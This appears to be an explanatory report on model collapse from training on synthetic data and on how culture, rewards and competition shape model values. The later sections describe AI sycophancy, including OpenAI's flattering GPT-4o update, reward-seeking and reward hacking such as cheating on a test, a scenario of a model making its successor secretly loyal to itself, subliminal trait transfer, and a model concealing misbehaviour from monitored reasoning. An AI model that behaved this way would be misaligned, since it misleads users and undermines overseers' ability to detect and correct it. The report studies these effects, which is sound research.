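| Texts with the trait, out of 1,000 | Chance of loss after one round | Chance of loss after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% |
| 3 | 5% | 60% |
| 10 | less than 0.01% | 18% |
| 100 | almost none | almost none |

This is cultural drift, in which neither the model nor its readers favor common traits. The expected share of each trait stays the same because the few rare traits that survive become more common. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) proposes defining collapse by what almost certainly happens to a single line of models, rather than by an average across many lines. A developer trains only one line, so a trait's survival in some other line is of little use.

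*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made this problem famous. The researchers trained a language model on human text, then trained nine more generations, each on the output of the one before. According to Popular Science's *AI trained on AI churns out gibberish garbage*, a passage about church architecture degraded until the last model only repeated the phrase "black@tailed jackrabbits".

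That example is much more dramatic than the average result. In the 2023 version of the research, the models' error on human text rose at first, then levelled off between 12.5% and 50% above the original model's. Later models mostly produced text that had a high probability under the original model, along with some strange text that the original model would never have produced.

### When the old data stays

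The dialect word example depends on the developer deleting the old archive. Keeping the archive makes a large difference, which is easiest to see if each model learns only one thing, such as average sentence length.

The first model estimates the average from 100 human sentences, with an expected squared error of v, and then writes 100 sentences of its own. If the second model learns only from those, its own estimation adds another v to the first model's error, for a total of 2v. If this continues, the expected squared error after t models is t · v, which grows without limit.

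Suppose instead that the second model learns from the human sentences and the new ones together. The new batch is now only half of the data, so its random error shifts the average half as far and adds v/4. The next batch is a third of the data and adds v/9. The total is

v · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = (π²/6) · v ≈ 1.64v

If the first model's error is v, the error after ten models is 10v when each batch of data replaces the last and 1.55v when the batches accumulate. The human share of the data falls towards zero in both cases. With accumulation, the error never exceeds π²/6 times v, or about 1.64v. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) takes its name from this limit and extends the result to other statistical models. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues had already reported in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that generative models avoid collapse when synthetic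 data accumulates beside the original data.

When synthetic text is added to an archive without replacing the original text, rare items remain, but their share can shrink. Suppose a dialect word makes up 1 in 1,000 words of the original text, and a model never produces it, perhaps because its sampling rule discards unlikely words. After nine synthetic batches, each as large as the original text, the word's share falls to 1 in 10,000.

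*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches a much gloomier conclusion about mixed data. It finds that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share of the training data shrinks towards zero, and that larger models usually degrade more if the synthetic data differs significantly from real data. Collapse persists because more data can reduce random error but not a consistent bias. For example, the AI pages that Dolezal and colleagues studied scored about twice as high for positive sentiment as other pages. If such pages made up a third of a training set, its average positive-sentiment score would be about a third too high, and adding more pages in the same proportions wouldn't change that.

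These results conflict less than they seem to. Accumulation stops the error from growing forever, but it doesn't reduce it to the level that human data alone would give.

### Which case resembles practice

Researchers disagree about collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one case, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then stayed level. The experimenters called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought the same graph showed collapse being avoided, because the error had stopped rising.

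Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the alarming results mostly come from unrealistic experiments, in which model output completely replaces earlier data. In practice, older data remains available after a model is trained. Successive versions of Meta's Llama were trained on 1.4 trillion, 2 trillion and 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the leading developers already hold large collections of older human text. Schaeffer and his colleague Sanmi Koyejo also worked on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so they are not neutral, but they are surely right that complete replacement is a poor description of web data.

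Full accumulation is also an inexact description, because developers filter and sample from a growing pile of text. The amount of human text in a training run can therefore fall even though the old text still exists. Schaeffer and colleagues say error appears to stabilise in this case too, but they knew of no proof.

Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that complete collapse would be extremely slow. In the copying model, the expected number of rounds until only one variant remains grows with the size of the archive and its initial variety. With 1,000 texts split evenly between two variants, it takes about 1,400 rounds. With a quadrillion tokens, they estimate that people could train trillions of models before noticing complete collapse begin. Rare items, however, disappear in the first few rounds. They predict that some rare content will be lost, though they can't say how much or how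 fast.

More recently, researchers have studied how much human data is needed to prevent model collapse. Tom's Guide's *AI is destroying itself with 'data cannibalism'* describes a May 2026 study in which a single real data point prevented collapse in a class of simple statistical models, regardless of the amount of synthetic data. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), however, cites evidence that small fixed shares of real data are not enough.

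The copying example suggests how both could be right. Suppose some of the 1,000 texts in each round are new human texts, all different, and the rest are copies from the round before. Even one new text per round prevents the archive from settling permanently on a single text, but it preserves very little variety.

| New human texts per round, out of 1,000 | Human originals behind the archive in the long run |
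|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | about 13 |
| 10 | about 80 |
| 100 | about 400 |

A developer may need little new human data just to keep a model working, but needs far more for the model to know about unusual recipes.

The source of synthetic data matters as well as the amount. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another. A model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing if everything it learns traces back to stable sources. It collapses if data reaches it, even indirectly, from models that have no such source.

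### Training on what people picked

The models discussed so far were trained on random samples of earlier output. In practice, people publish some outputs and discard others, which is called curation. Ferbach and colleagues studied this case mathematically.

In their model, a user sees K candidates and picks one. Each candidate x has a reward r(x), which measures how much users like it, and its chance of being picked is

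e^r(x) / (sum of e^r over all K candidates)

The next model learns from the picked items. If it learns their distribution perfectly and K is very large, the share of x becomes

p(next) = p · e^r(x) / (mean of e^r)

This is the replicator rule, with e^r as the fitness. It also matches the formula for preference training given earlier. Ferbach and colleagues show that t rounds of retraining have the same effect as preference training with β equal to 1/t. A company could therefore move its models towards users' preferences by training them on what users chose to publish, without collecting ratings.

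With fewer candidates, the change is smaller. Suppose half of a model's pictures have a dreamy style, and e^r is 1.5 times as high for these as for the others.

| Candidates per choice | Start | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 55% | 60% | 65% |
| 4 | 50% | 58% | 65% | 71% |
| Very many | 50% | 60% | 69% | 77% |

With two candidates, the rule reduces exactly to the content-bias model from Mesoudi's tutorial, with a switching probability of 0.2. The user can't favour dreamy pictures when both candidates have the same style.

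Ferbach and colleagues prove that users' average reward keeps rising until the model produces only items with the highest reward. The rise in each round depends on how much the rewards vary, so it shrinks as the outputs become equally popular. The outputs lose variety only in how much users like them, so styles that users like equally well keep their relative shares, at least if the training sample is large enough to prevent drift.

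Human data keeps the favourite from taking over completely. If half of the human pictures are dreamy, developers mix the human pictures into every round, and there are very many candidates, the long-run share of dreamy pictures is as follows:

| Human share of training data | Dreamy pictures in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 87% |
| 50% | 59% |
| Two thirds | 55% |

The general proof that a model stays close to its human data applies only when curated outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of outputs users choose among. If they choose among four, that means less than a quarter. Above that limit the model might still stay close, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

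Ferbach and colleagues also ran experiments with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as airplanes, cats and frogs. In each round, an image generator made 50,000 pictures and a program playing the user kept 2,500. When the program favoured airplanes, the generator produced almost nothing else after ten rounds. When it favoured any picture that an image classifier could identify confidently, the categories still became more and more unequal, because some are easier to identify than others. This second result is more worrying, because selecting pictures only for clarity can make some categories rarer.

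When two thirds of the training data was real, the categories stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose a little. No people took part in the selection, so the experiments test the mathematics but not whether real users' preferences are this consistent.

### Picking with an agenda

Companies can have reasons to influence what a rival's model learns. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) imagine a company that recruits people to pick bad outputs on a competitor's platform. They extend Ferbach's model by assuming that a fraction φ of the picks come from these people, who have their own reward function.

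The result depends on the covariance between the two groups' rewards. If the recruits mostly like what genuine users like, the model still improves for those users. If their tastes are opposed, it may get worse. Strength of feeling matters too. In the dreamy pictures example with very many candidates, genuine users raise the dreamy share from 50% to 60%. People who favour other pictures ninefold would reduce it to 10%. A fifth of the picks going to this second group is enough to cancel the preference of everyone else:

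0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%

The opposing group need not be malicious. Devoted fans of a particular style could have the same effect if they publish what they pick.

Wei and Zhang tested attacks on an image generator whose simulated users liked airplanes most and trucks least. An attacker could reverse 20% of the recorded preferences between pairs of pictures. The generator produced mainly the three least popular categories when the attacker chose the pairs carefully, but still made a fair number of airplanes and cars when the pairs were chosen at random. The attacker had the advantage of knowing genuine users' preferences from its own platform.

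Adding real photographs moved the generator's output back towards the mixture of categories in those photographs, but not towards what users wanted. Human data keeps a model close to past culture, so it can limit an attack, but the developer can't learn from it which new preferences are genuine.

### Preferences that move with the model

Both of these models assume that a person's taste stays fixed. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, drop that assumption. They represent users' preferences as a list of numbers w, with one for each feature of a picture or text, and let exposure change it:

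w(next) = (1 − β) · w + β · (average features of the model's output)

If β is 0.01, users' preferences move 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round. Users then pick from the new output with their new preferences, and the model trains on the picks.

Without human data, an early advantage can become permanent. A style that starts out common and popular gets picked more often, which makes it more common and makes users like it more. A different style could have won from a different start. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in", a form of positive frequency dependence. It weakens the case for treating users' final preferences as proof that they got what they wanted.

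With a large enough share of human data, only one long-run outcome is mathematically possible, whatever the starting preferences. The sufficient condition for this never allows synthetic data to exceed a sixth of the total, and it would allow less than one part in ten billion for the users in the main experiment, who chose very decisively.

The experiments suggest that much less human data is enough. Wei and colleagues retrained an image generator for 20 rounds with simulated users. When those users initially preferred airplanes, airplanes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95%, while an initial preference for cats led cats to dominate instead. When real photographs made up 90% of the training data, all ten categories stayed close to equal whichever preference the users started with.

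These runs don't show much co-evolution. With β at 0.01, the original preference still had at least 82% of its weight after 20 rounds, so fixed preferences would probably have led to nearly the same collapse. Wei and colleagues varied β, though, and found the same general pattern. They also assume that exposure always makes people like something more. Podcast speakers' use of "delve" suggests otherwise, since they took the word up for a while and then used it less than expected.

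Developers could also choose the human data to suit their goals. Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to remain at 8% or more of the output, and assumed that photographs of them were expensive. An equal mix of all ten categories met this target when 80% of the training data was real, but not when 50% was. A mix chosen to meet the target did so with 33% real data, at about two thirds of the cost of the successful equal mix. However, someone has to decide in advance which kinds of content to protect.

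### Why human language survives

Human language has passed through a similar loop for thousands of generations, with each generation learning from the one before. Smith, Kirby and colleagues (2024) argue in *Cultural evolution can help to interpret AI model collapse*, a letter to *Nature*, that language avoids collapse because people need it to communicate. Learning favours simple languages, and the simplest would use one word for everything, but its speakers couldn't ask for salt rather than pepper.

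An experiment by Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Smith shows both pressures. Participants learned made-up words for 27 meanings, and each participant's answers became the next one's lessons. *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (2026) re-analyses the results. Within ten generations, the 27 words shrank to between two and five. When the experimenters removed words with more than one meaning from each set of lessons, an average of about 16 different words survived. The participants weren't communicating, so the removal rule was only a substitute for the need to be understood.

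Simplification can also be useful. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* describes simulations in which chains of learners began with random pairings of signals and meanings. The early languages were complicated and still couldn't express everything. Later ones were compact and could express every meaning, because parts of each signal stood for parts of the meaning.

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested the argument on two 7-billion-parameter language models, Llama 2 and Mistral. The models wrote 50,000 passages in each of ten generations. Each time, the researchers retrained the original model on the newest passages, so changes could accumulate only in the text. They compared three rules for which passages to keep: all of them, a random 70%, or the 70% that scored best when a larger model tested whether a passage could answer questions,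 stayed consistent and survived summarising.

Without a filter, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Constructions that depend on context disappeared early, including rhetorical questions and sentences like "It was the river that flooded". Irregular verb forms fell by 43%, and the models began to write "wringed" instead of "wrung".

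The main test measured whether sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. When Llama was trained on its own unfiltered output, its score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 in three generations and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The final score was 0.33 with random filtering and 0.48 with the task-based filter. Simplification first made the language more orderly and then damaged it, in line with the theory.

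The random filter shows that the benefit didn't come just from discarding passages. It doesn't show that usefulness for communication was the cause, because the task-based filter may also have removed badly written text. A filter based only on fluency would be a good comparison. The task-based filter also protected structure better than it protected variety. Irregular verb forms still fell by 15%, and a language can lose forms like "wrung" and still work.

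*Position* (2026), a paper about communities with little training data, accepts that repeated learning can improve a language's structure but warns that models may forget differences between closely related things. This loss could most harm people whose speech and customs are already rare in the data.

### What developers disclose

Developers openly use synthetic data in post-training. The makers of Olmo 3 published millions of AI-written examples for its post-training. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes synthetic data as increasingly important in post-training language models generally. Nvidia has released synthetic personas (invented descriptions of people) and says it uses them to train its Nemotron models. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), a paper on Nvidia's synthetic data software, lists persona sets for several countries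 and one American set meant to match real-world distributions.

Developers also pay for human material. Aaron Snoswell of QUT, an Australian university, points to OpenAI's partnerships with Shutterstock, the Associated Press and News Corp, and to the unusually large number of people OpenAI credited with data work on GPT-4. Snoswell takes both as hints that good data has become harder to find.

These disclosures concern data that developers made or bought deliberately. They don't show how much AI text comes in with web pages, or how much human text the filters remove along with the AI text. Outsiders therefore can't work out which row of the earlier tables is closest to a commercial model. Even if developers published the human share, outsiders would still need to know how much of it was new, because 10% new human writing would affect variety very differently from 10% copies of the same old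 encyclopedia.

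## How culture and competition shape model values

A model's values are its stable tendencies in what it recommends, refuses and pursues. This definition doesn't require the model to have feelings or convictions. If a chatbot advises people to apologise after a quarrel, no matter who asks or how they phrase the question, that tendency is one of its values.

Models acquire values from text about AI in their training data, from users' approval and from the output of other models. Customers also influence those values when they choose between competing models, because companies build on the ones that sell. In the Price equation's terms, training text mostly changes what a new model inherits, while approval and purchases select among behaviours that models already show.

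### Stories about AI in training data

Developers usually tell a chatbot that it is an AI assistant. A model trained to predict text may then behave as AI systems do in its training text, which includes films about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive ones.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text. The first model learned from ordinary web text. The second learned from the same text after a filter removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines negatively, about 9% of the main training text. The third and fourth learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AIs in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other. Other language models wrote these documents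 in forms such as news articles, lectures and science fiction.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it two options in each of 4,174 scenarios. In one scenario, the assistant designs its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the assistant's. The synthetic documents described situations similar to those in 2,671 scenarios, but none matched the other 1,503.

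| Training text | Bad choices, scenarios with matching documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, without text about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a large effect, even in scenarios that the documents didn't cover. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Guessing would produce 50% bad choices, so the ordinary model's 45% doesn't necessarily mean that it had learned to misbehave. Adding bad examples also made no difference in the scenarios without matching documents. The filtered model did better than the ordinary one, but the filter removed neutral discussion of AI as well as frightening stories, so removing either could explain the improvement.

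All four models then went through the same post-training, which included safety examples. When also instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model given good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model given bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can target bad behaviour more easily if the model already has a clear representation of it. If so, removing every dark story about AI from the training data could be a mistake.

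These were small models answering two-option questions. The answers show what each model predicts an AI assistant would do, which may differ from what the model itself would do during a long task with real tools.

People click on negative headlines and remember threats, so a story about a machine that turns on its makers probably gets copied more than one about a machine that does its job. A developer can offset this bias without changing what people write. In the experiment, 1% of the training text was enough, and adding the good examples only in the last tenth of base training achieved most of the benefit. Average performance on seven ability tests fell by at most 4 percentage points.

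### Approval from users

Sycophancy is the habit of telling people what they want to hear. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

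A hypothetical example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 for quality and 0.6 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.8 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of w and quality has a weight of 1 − w, flattery earns the higher reward when

0.8(1 − w) + 0.9w > 1.0(1 − w) + 0.6w

which means when w is above 0.4. If w starts at 0.3, two changes that each add 0.06 would be harmless separately, but together they would raise it to 0.42.

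OpenAI's tests were poorly suited to catching the problem. In a small user trial, the company looked at ratings, preferences and usage, which would favour flattery for the same reasons the training did. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because users seemed to like it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

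We can't tell from this episode how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no comparison with a version trained without those ratings. El and Zou ran a more controlled test of training for approval. Training on simulated audiences' choices made most kinds of harmful content more common, but the experiment didn't measure flattery.

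### Traits that spread without a reward of their own

Sycophancy can also spread when developers reward only correct answers. In reinforcement learning, a model generates several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the Price equation describes what happens to any trait during this process. An answer's fitness is its new probability divided by its old one. For a trait visible in the answer, the alteration term is zero, because the same flattering sentence is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. The trait therefore spreads whenever the answers that have it tend to gain probability, even if the reward doesn't depend on it. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking and compare it to Dmitry Belyaev's silver foxes, which he bred only for tameness but which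 also developed floppy ears and curled tails.

One study trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Most versions of the training added a hint, such as "Another person suggested D", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Sycophancy was measured by giving the model the same question with different wrong hints and counting how often its answer followed the hint.

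| Hints that were correct during training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| No hints | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

The questions had four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Sycophancy appeared only where the hint was right more often than that. Agreement was a useful shortcut for a model that couldn't yet do the arithmetic, even though it wasn't part of the reward.

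The next table shows how the shortcut can take over, starting with a hypothetical model that follows the hint in 40% of its answers. Each training step makes correct answers 20% more likely relative to wrong ones, while the accuracies stay fixed.

| Accuracy without the hint | Accuracy of hints | Hint-following after 1 step | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 42% | 80% |
| 25% | 10% | 39% | 27% |
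| 99% | 75% | 39% | 23% |

A model that learns arithmetic early gains little from relying on hints. This may be why some runs did not become sycophantic while others with the same hint accuracy did, although three runs per setting are too few to tell. In ordinary use, people's suggestions are probably right more often than chance, so training for accuracy could also make models more likely to agree with users.

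Soubki and colleagues' estimates from the equation closely matched the measured changes, both in hint-following and in internal features of a larger model. However, the equation can't forecast how a training run will end.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tries to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, predicts that if total compute stays the same, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

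A reward-seeking model reasons about what would score well and acts on it. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes this from reward-hacking, which means earning a high reward in ways the designers didn't intend. For example, a model might consider cheating on a programming test, decide that the grader would probably notice, and write honest code instead. This model is seeking reward without hacking it, but its good behaviour depends on expecting the grader to notice cheating.

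Suppose a model can earn reward on a task either with a trick that works only on that task or by working out what the grader wants, which works on every task. The trick starts out 100 times as common. Each training step on a task multiplies the trick's weight by e^0.06 and the weight of reasoning about the grader by e^0.04. Steps on other tasks don't affect the trick, but they strengthen the reasoning just as much. After 200 steps spread evenly over M tasks, the ratio of reasoning to trick is

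0.01 · e^(200 · (0.04 − 0.06/M))

| Number of tasks | Reasoning about the grader for each use of the trick |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 16 |

The result depends on how well reasoning learned on one task carries over to others. If it didn't carry over at all, the trick would win no matter how many tasks there were. In a related toy model, *Physics of RL* finds that more varied training can make reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out rarer.

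Evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning makes real models seek reward. In July 2026 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experiment with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning. They used synthetic documents to teach each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) used the same method on Olmo 3 and found no such effect. (RLVR is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.) Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce reward-seeking, or the effect may be specific to o3.

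What a model learns before reinforcement learning also matters. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" effects, in which training amplifies traits that were already common. Training can only reward behaviours that the model tries, and the ones it tries often have more chances to be rewarded. If stories about AI determine which behaviours a model tries first, they could therefore have a larger effect than the two-option questions suggest.

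### Traits in another model's output

Developers often train models on text that other models wrote. Most of the traits passed on this way, such as a polite tone or a preference for lists, are visible in the text, and a developer can filter them out. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that some traits also pass through unrelated text, an effect they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the method Cloud and colleagues used. They told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats, for example, and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on those numbers. The training data contained no mention of cats, yet the student sometimes named cats as its favourite animal. They found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a Qwen model. Other researchers later found it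 in one of Google's Gemma models.

The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A simplified calculation shows why a common origin matters. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Its output on any text then changes by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how the output responds to each weight. If the student trains to match this output by reducing the squared error, its own weights move in proportion to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

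Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever text they use. If the student starts with different weights, it has a different J, and the guarantee no longer holds.

The calculation gives the direction of the movement but not its size, which could be too small to matter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by leaving a model's original weights alone and adjusting a small number of added ones. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't check whether the GPT results depend on LoRA. If they do, subliminal learning is a smaller concern for developers who retrain all of a model's weights.

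The need for a related base model also limits how far these traits can spread. A hidden preference could pass from one version of a company's model to the next, or between the many models that developers build on the same open base, but it is unlikely to pass from Claude to Gemini through text on an unrelated subject. Visible habits can spread between unrelated models because any model can learn to imitate them.

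### Customers choosing between models

Users' approval changes a model through training, and customers' choices affect which models companies keep offering and which they build on. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update is some evidence that customers reward agreeable models. People who tried the update seemed to like it, so the company released it. But the trial was small and measured early reactions. Someone who enjoys flattery for a week may be tired of it after a year, or may have stopped trusting it after it led to a bad decision.

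Buyers who need reliable work have reasons to resist flattery. A law firm that uses a model to check contracts loses money if the model agrees with a mistaken lawyer. There is little direct evidence that such buyers make models less flattering, although some developers expect customers to care about safe conduct. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers an open model for programming and similar work, advertises that it refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. The model complies with 81.5% of harmless ones, so customers who value caution must also accept some needless refusals.

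*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses an evolutionary model to study how selection might resolve conflicts between finishing a task and following a rule. In its example, the environment rewards finishing the task in 80% of generations and following the rule in the other 20%. Every copy of an AI agent faces the same conditions. Copies that choose the rewarded action reproduce, and the rest disappear. In the table, each successful copy leaves two descendants.

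| Copies that put the task first | Average success of a copy | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | none |
| 80% | 68% | 21% |
| 95% | 77% | 5% |
| 100% | 80% | extinction |

A copy has the best chance of success if it always puts the task first, but if every copy does this, the whole population dies out the first time the environment rewards following the rule instead. The population grows fastest when copies choose each action as often as the environment rewards it.

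The assumption that copies share a fate is more realistic for AI than for people, since one scandal can damage every copy of a model at once. The assumption of extinction is much less realistic. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update and kept operating, and a company that can recover from a failure has less reason to hedge against it. Brennan and colleagues show that the best mix of actions can change when they relax their assumptions. They also point out that matching what the environment rewards is alignment only if the environment rewards good conduct.

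Customers may also choose a model that serves them at other people's expense. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users whose AI assistants play games about shared resources. Less successful users copy the models and instructions of more successful ones.

A standard public goods game shows how competition between assistants can go wrong. Four assistants each have 10 coins, and the game doubles whatever they contribute and divides the total equally among all four. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 20. If one keeps its coins, it ends with 25 and the others with 15. Users who compare results will want the selfish assistant, but if everyone adopts it, each ends with 10.

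### Values that developers choose

Developers can work against all of these pressures because they choose the training text and the rewards. RLHF Book's *Lecture 13*, part of an online textbook, describes how Anthropic does this. In 2023 the company published a constitution for its Claude models that drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and Anthropic's own research. Anthropic uses the constitution to help generate the examples the model learns from. Starting with Claude 3, it also trained character traits directly, and researchers checked how each one changed the model's behaviour.

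OpenAI trained models on realistic conversations about subjects such as health, law and engineering, rewarding traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. It reported improvements well beyond the situations used in training. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results with the open model GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results with other models. They suspect that their synthetic training data wasn't good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

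Developers can also penalise a trait they see spreading. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a score for the unwanted trait from the reward, which requires a reliable way to measure it. Brennan and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers penalised misbehaviour visible in a model's written reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the model kept misbehaving but stopped showing it in its reasoning.

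Later training can also undo earlier values. In the model by Brennan and colleagues, an agent counts how often each action has been rewarded and chooses actions in proportion to those counts. Suppose people have rewarded it 90 times for following a rule and 10 times for doing the task instead, so that it breaks the rule 10% of the time. If it then moves to a setting that rewards only the task, it will break the rule 25% of the time after 20 experiences and half the time after 80. If it had started with ten times as much experience of people, it would take 800 experiences to reach half.

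Developers also have commercial reasons to choose some traits over others. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* suggests that companies are more likely to use character training to appeal to users than to make models safer, and notes that the same methods can instil any trait. Even a well-meaning developer has to decide whose preferences to follow. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that one default personality couldn't suit them all.

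### How models change people's opinions

People's writing and choices shape models, and models also influence people. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which models changed people's views through writing suggestions, search results and conversation. In one, by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote about social media with an assistant that favoured one side. Their posts and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards both moved towards the assistant's position.

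Such influence can be beneficial. Thomas Costello and colleagues had people discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that argued against it, and participants' belief fell by about a fifth on average. Qiu and colleagues are more concerned about models then learning from the people they have influenced. They call the result lock-in if one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade.

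In their mathematical version, one AI model and N − 1 users all try to estimate the same unknown number. In every round, each makes a new, imprecise measurement and combines it with the beliefs they receive from others. Users learn only from the AI model, which learns from all of them. The AI model gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI model's belief a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting that belief as much as one's own.

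The trouble comes from double counting. A user's belief goes to the AI model and returns as part of its answer, and the user mistakes it for independent evidence. One trip around this loop multiplies the borrowed confidence by

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂

If this number is below 1, the echo fades and everyone eventually finds the right answer. If it is above 1, confidence in old beliefs grows exponentially while new measurements accumulate at a steady rate, so early errors become permanent. With 100 users and both weights at 0.11, the number is 1.21, and after 50 trips around the loop, an early belief counts about 14,000 times as much. With both weights at 0.09, the number is 0.81 and the echo almost disappears.

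Qiu and colleagues consider this a weak condition, since with 100 users both weights need only exceed 0.1. But they acknowledge that people tend to trust each source in a group less as the group grows. If the AI model treated its 100 users as one source, λ₁ would be 0.01, and lock-in would require users to trust the AI model more than themselves. The calculation also assumes that nobody notices the repetition and users never discuss their beliefs with one another.

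In a simulation, 100 copies of GPT-4.1 nano held opinions taken from an online debating forum and consulted another copy that they treated as an expert. This "expert" only summarised the group's own opinions. On all four topics, the groups ended up close to one extreme. However, the same model played every part, and copies of one model often converge when they talk to each other. Repeating the simulation with an expert that hadn't learned from the group would show how much the feedback loop contributed.

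### Diversity in user conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They extracted millions of concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts grouped under general ones. Their main measure of diversity is

D = 1 − log(average of T / S) / log T

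where T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and S is the size of the smallest group that contains both members of a random pair. If every pair is unrelated, S equals T and D is 1. In a tree of a million concepts, if every pair shares a group of 1,000, D is 0.5.

They focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in users' messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5, which is weak support for a general loss of diversity. The results were more consistent around the three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at each switch.

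Most other influences on conversations change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend at a switch to a new version suggests that the new version contributed to it. A further analysis followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for time, language and other factors. All six measures of diversity were lower after more switches, but only two of the differences were statistically significant, and the main measure narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.07).

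Even if the new versions caused the bends, the feedback loop may not be the reason. New versions differ from old ones in abilities and style as well as in any opinions learned from recent users, so people may have asked them different questions. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why diversity fell and call their evidence preliminary.

The measure also covers the subjects people raise, not the positions they take. If everyone started asking about the same election, measured diversity would fall even if they disagreed about it as much as before.

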